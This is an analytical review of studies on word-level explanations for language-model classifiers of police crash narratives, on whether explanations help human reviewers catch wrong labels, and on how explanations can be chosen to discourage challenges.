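If the lower figures are right, the experts are an unreliable standard, since pairs of them reportedly gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. With that much disagreement, a classifier could match individual experts at most about 81% of the time on average, so the 94% for Claude must refer to some combined verdict, presumably the majority's. The study is better evidence that one model gave too much weight to a word than that accurate models generally disagree with experts.

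### Words that predict and factors that cause

Other crash studies use word scores to look for causes of severe crashes. *Explainable Language Models for the Identification of Factors Influencing Crash Severity Levels* (2024) describes a BERT-based classifier that rated crash severity from Missouri State Highway Patrol narratives. It was right 98% of the time, compared with 96% for XGBoost, and SHAP then listed words associated with each severity level.

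*A Cross-Cultural Crash Pattern Analysis in the United States and Jordan* (2025) uses narratives from the same police force and reports 99.5% accuracy in separating fatal from non-fatal crashes. About 7.5% of the Missouri crashes were fatal, so always answering "non-fatal" would be right about 92.5% of the time. SHAP linked fatal crashes to words such as "overturned", "alcohol" and "tree", but also to "hours", "scene" and "hospital". The article interprets the last three as signs of serious injuries and slow emergency response, and recommends faster response times.

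A simpler interpretation is that officers use set phrases when they report a death. A narrative might state that the driver died at the scene at 2140 hours, or later in hospital. The researchers removed the words "pronounced" and "fatality" before training but deliberately kept "death" and "killing". The classifier may therefore have relied on words that state the outcome. That would be fine for filling in a missing severity code, but it would reveal little about why people died.

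SHAP was still useful here, because an analyst who sees "hospital" near the top of the list should realize that the text reveals the outcome the classifier is supposed to predict. The article instead treats the word as a clue about road safety. It acknowledges that SHAP cannot establish causation, but still recommends better guardrails and road curves because "overturned" was prominent.

Zhen and Yang (2025), in *CrashSage*, fine-tuned a Llama model to judge crash severity from written accounts of crashes in Washington State. Software had assembled these accounts from coded fields and an LLM had rewritten them, so they were not officers' narratives. The researchers scored each word with a gradient-based method. For one serious crash, the milepost number, 35.42, and "MAINLINE", part of the road's description, scored highest. For a minor crash, the year, 2022, scored highest, and an LLM then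 listed it under "environmental factors".

"Intoxication" also scored highly in the serious crash, although the text said there had been none. Zhen and Yang conclude that intoxication is critically important to the model's prediction. But the model might instead be responding to the word regardless of the "no", or using the whole phrase as evidence that the drivers were sober. Zhen and Yang could have distinguished these possibilities by deleting the "no" and running the model again.

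Even a perfectly faithful score would show only that the model used a word. If "alcohol" raises the probability of "fatal", an analyst still has to establish that the word usually means somebody had been drinking, since officers also write "no alcohol involved". She also has to rule out other explanations for the association, such as drunk drivers being more often on dark rural roads. *Injury Severity on Traffic Crashes* (Arteaga, Paz and Park, 2020) took a useful first step by comparing LIME's results with those of a conventional regression on the coded data. Agreement makes an association more credible, but both results could reflect the same hidden cause.

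Neither the Missouri research nor *CrashSage* appears to have tested its explanations on the analysts meant to use them. Their evidence that the explanations help is that the highlighted words look meaningful to the researchers.

### Experiments on judging a model's output

The closest experiment to reviewing safety records is a fact-checking study in which people also had to judge a model's reading of a text. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had rated each claim true or false based on two documents, and half of its ratings were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the rating or do more research.

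Everyone saw the model's certainty as a percentage and could open both documents with a click. One group received nothing more, a second also received written reasons for the rating, and a third received an explanation of what made the model more or less certain.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the rating | Explanation of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the rating when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
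| Used the rating when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Average helpfulness score, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, tested the use of wrong ratings separately and also found no clear difference. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Each group made about 276 decisions about wrong ratings, and an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 26% would require about 330 per group, even if all the decisions were independent.

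Participants who received explanations were much less likely to open all the documents. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, and some participants said that a flawed explanation had helped them spot a mistake. But if an agency adds explanations so that its staff will check labels more carefully, the staff may end up reading less of the original record.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of over-reliance in a different kind of task. Its 320 participants saw short tables of facts about students or adults, with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student would pass a course or the adult earned more than a set amount. The predictions were correct about 67% to 76% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive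 explanation.

None of the explanations measurably changed how often people were right. Participants who saw neutral explanations followed GPT-4o more often than those who saw only its predictions, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. People took longest to respond after extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations appeared word by word, and the timer started only when they were complete, so the recorded times understate how much time reading them adds.

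People can follow a model more often without becoming more or less accurate overall. In the invented table of 1,000 narratives, the classifier flagged 250 crashes as secondary, 150 of them correctly. Suppose a reviewer checks all 250 flags:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted, out of 150 | 140 | 146 |
| False flags accepted, out of 100 | 30 | 36 |
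| Reviewer's mistakes | 40 | 40 |

The reviewer makes 40 mistakes with or without explanations, but six more drivers get a false label when she sees them. She also agrees with the classifier more often, 182 times instead of 170, which a manager could misread as an improvement in the classifier. Agencies that rely on human review, as Homeland Security does for its software's leads, therefore need to measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, as well as whether they look at the outputs.

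Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for that measurement. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a predictive-policing experiment with 180 people, participants rated visual explanations more useful than no explanation. None of the participants had ever worked for the police, so their ratings are weak evidence of how useful officers would find the explanations.

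### When an explanation has something to add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a theoretical reason to expect small gains. Software computes an explanation from the text and the label. A reader who already has both, and who knows how often each kind of text goes with each correct answer, can therefore learn nothing more from it:

R(text, label, explanation) = R(text, label)

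R is the best average score such an ideal reader could achieve with the information in brackets. Real readers get tired and miss things, so an explanation can help by pointing to something they overlooked. How much it can help depends on how much they miss without it.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments that fit this account. In one, people had to identify fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words with the highest LIME scores raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words LIME chose. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or take the classifier more seriously.

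In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were favourable. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The explanations added little to what people could already tell from the reviews.

Most crash narratives are probably more like the beer reviews than the fake hotel reviews, because they are short and trained people usually agree about what they state. In the Texas study, only 49 of 2,465 answers were unclear or disputed. A reviewer who reads an entire 35-word narrative has little need for software to highlight three words. Explanations are more useful when the record is long or the reviewer has to compare several documents.

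The Iowa experts may have disagreed about whether a crash was intersection-related because they applied different definitions to the same short narrative. A clear coding rule could resolve that kind of disagreement, but word scores cannot.

Guo and colleagues recommend first testing how well people do without explanations. If an agency's reviewers already catch nearly every wrong label by reading the narrative, the agency can skip explaining each label. If they miss many, it can give explanations to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and compare how many wrong labels each group accepts, how many correct labels it rejects, and how long it takes. The agency would need a set of records whose correct labels are known, including many that the classifier labeled wrong.

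### Evidence from professional coders

Hospital coding is more like safety-record coding than judging beer reviews is. Trained staff read clinical notes and assign codes from a long official list. Several trials have tested software that suggests codes, but most did not isolate the effect of explaining the suggestions.

In *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia* (2024), a randomised trial, AI suggestions cut the median coding time for longer texts by 46%, or about two minutes, but did not significantly change the time for shorter texts or improve accuracy for either. The longer texts averaged 307 words and the shorter ones 166, according to the trial's journal version. The average Iowa crash narrative is much shorter, at 38 words, so the trial gives an agency little reason to expect the same saving. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned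 LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports that ten certified specialists worked faster with software over 13 weeks and remained as accurate.

*MKE-Coder* (2025) comes closer to testing explanations, because its software shows the passages that support each suggested code. Coders with intermediate experience were about 3.3% more accurate with it than when they worked alone or with an older system. But only two coders at each level of experience took part, and the gain could have come from better suggestions rather than from the supporting passages.

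The coders said that seeing evidence made them trust and accept the software more. But for nearly half of the suggestions, the passages supported only part of the code, and the coders had to look for the rest of the evidence themselves. More trust helps when the evidence is complete, but a coder who stops reading after a partly supported suggestion could accept a wrong code.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), one professional fraud analyst said that explanations could point to data worth checking. Another double-checked the explanations but expected to work faster after learning to trust them. An agency would welcome that extra speed only if the analyst still caught errors.

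### What the analyst, the auditor and the driver need

Whether an explanation helps also depends on who receives it. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which draws on more than a hundred projects, identifies five uses for explanations, each with its own users and goals. One of its examples is software that predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct, so that a department can offer them training or counselling. An explanation that helps a developer debug such software may do little to help a supervisor choose an officer's training.

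An analyst cleaning up crash data can use word scores to get ideas about why a classifier fails. The scores work best on a batch of known errors. If "intersection" scored highly in 40 of 50 mislabeled records, she would have a pattern to test. She should form her own view of each record before seeing the classifier's label. Warren and colleagues describe a technique called cognitive forcing, in which people have to commit to an answer before the software reveals its own. An agency could do this by showing the narrative first, then the label, and the explanation only if the analyst's answer differed from the label. This takes more time than checking a label already on the screen, so the agency might reserve it for doubtful flags. Neither this technique nor a better explanation would help her find crashes that the classifier never flagged.

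An auditor needs to know how the classifier behaves on many records, so explanations of individual labels are a slow way to start. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit in which an LLM had to judge whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. The LLM received descriptions of the model's most important internal features. One feature didn't improve its accuracy, and five improved it by 4 percentage points, although the features contained enough information for a much larger gain. An LLM is a doubtful substitute for a professional auditor, but the result shows that an explanation can contain useful evidence that its recipient fails to use.

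An auditor of a crash classifier would usually learn more from a labelled test set and access to the saved model than from a SHAP list. If she were reviewing the Missouri classifier, she could delete every sentence that mentioned a death or a hospital and measure how much accuracy fell. The SHAP list would help her think of this test, but her evidence would come from the measured change in accuracy.

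A driver who wants to challenge a label needs to know whether it is wrong under the agency's definition. Suppose the Iowa crash in which one car pushed another into an intersection carried the wrong label in her record. The agency could tell her that 37.2% of the weight fell on "intersection". She might guess that the software gave the word too much weight, but she still wouldn't know whether the label was wrong.

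According to one of the Iowa experts, the rule is that the point of impact determines the location, regardless of where the vehicles end up. With that rule and a copy of the narrative, the driver could show in two lines that the label was wrong. She would also need to know where to send her objection, and someone with the authority to change the record would need to read it. The agency could provide all of this for a label from any classifier, including one it couldn't explain.

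The record and the coding rule are not always enough to reveal an error, however. Chen and colleagues trained an LLM on Michigan crash data, including drivers' ages, to infer what each driver had done wrong, which they describe as a proxy for liability. When they changed a driver's age to that of a teenager, the model became markedly more likely to assign a speeding or stopping violation. A young driver could not tell from her narrative and the coding rule that her age had affected the label. Somebody would have to change her age and run the model again.

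Even then, the agency would have to determine both whether the label on her record is right and whether the classifier treats young drivers unfairly. A person can settle the first question from the evidence about the crash, but the second requires tests on many records. Correcting her label would not fix how the classifier treats other teenagers.

### When the two sides have opposed interests

These uses assume that whoever supplies the explanation wants it to be helpful. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that explanations produced after the decision fail when the supplier would prefer the recipient not to object, because the supplier has too much freedom to choose which explanation to give.

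They argue that an algorithm represents the world only coarsely and incompletely, which limits what an explanation of its output can mention. They also argue that even within those limits, no single explanation is the true one, because different methods and settings produce different explanations and there is no mathematical basis for preferring one. A supplier can therefore choose an explanation that the recipient cannot contest, without falsifying anything or designing its model to deceive a particular explanation method.

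In the running example, an agency that wanted to discourage a challenge could report only the Shapley value for "earlier", which might lead the driver to think her label would be the same without that word. The agency could just as correctly report that the label changes without it, which would show her exactly what to dispute.

The problem won't arise with every label, since a road agency may not care whether one particular crash counts as secondary. It is more serious when a dispatch centre has to justify giving low priority to a call from someone who later died, because the centre could be sued and its explanation would be part of its defence.

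Someone other than the supplier could choose the explanation. A regulator could fix the method and settings in advance. The person affected, or an expert acting for her, could also choose changes to the text and have an independent body test them on a saved copy of the model. If replacing "an earlier collision" with "a red light" changes the label, neither side can alter that result by choosing a different explanation method. The CJEU's ruling on credit scores may offer a route in Europe, because companies cannot withhold trade secrets from a court or data-protection authority.

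This reply answers the objection about choice, but anyone who makes it accepts that an explanation chosen by one side should not settle a dispute. The agency would have to keep the model, prove that the saved copy is the one it used, and pay for independent tests. No test of the model can supply facts that the officer left out of the narrative.
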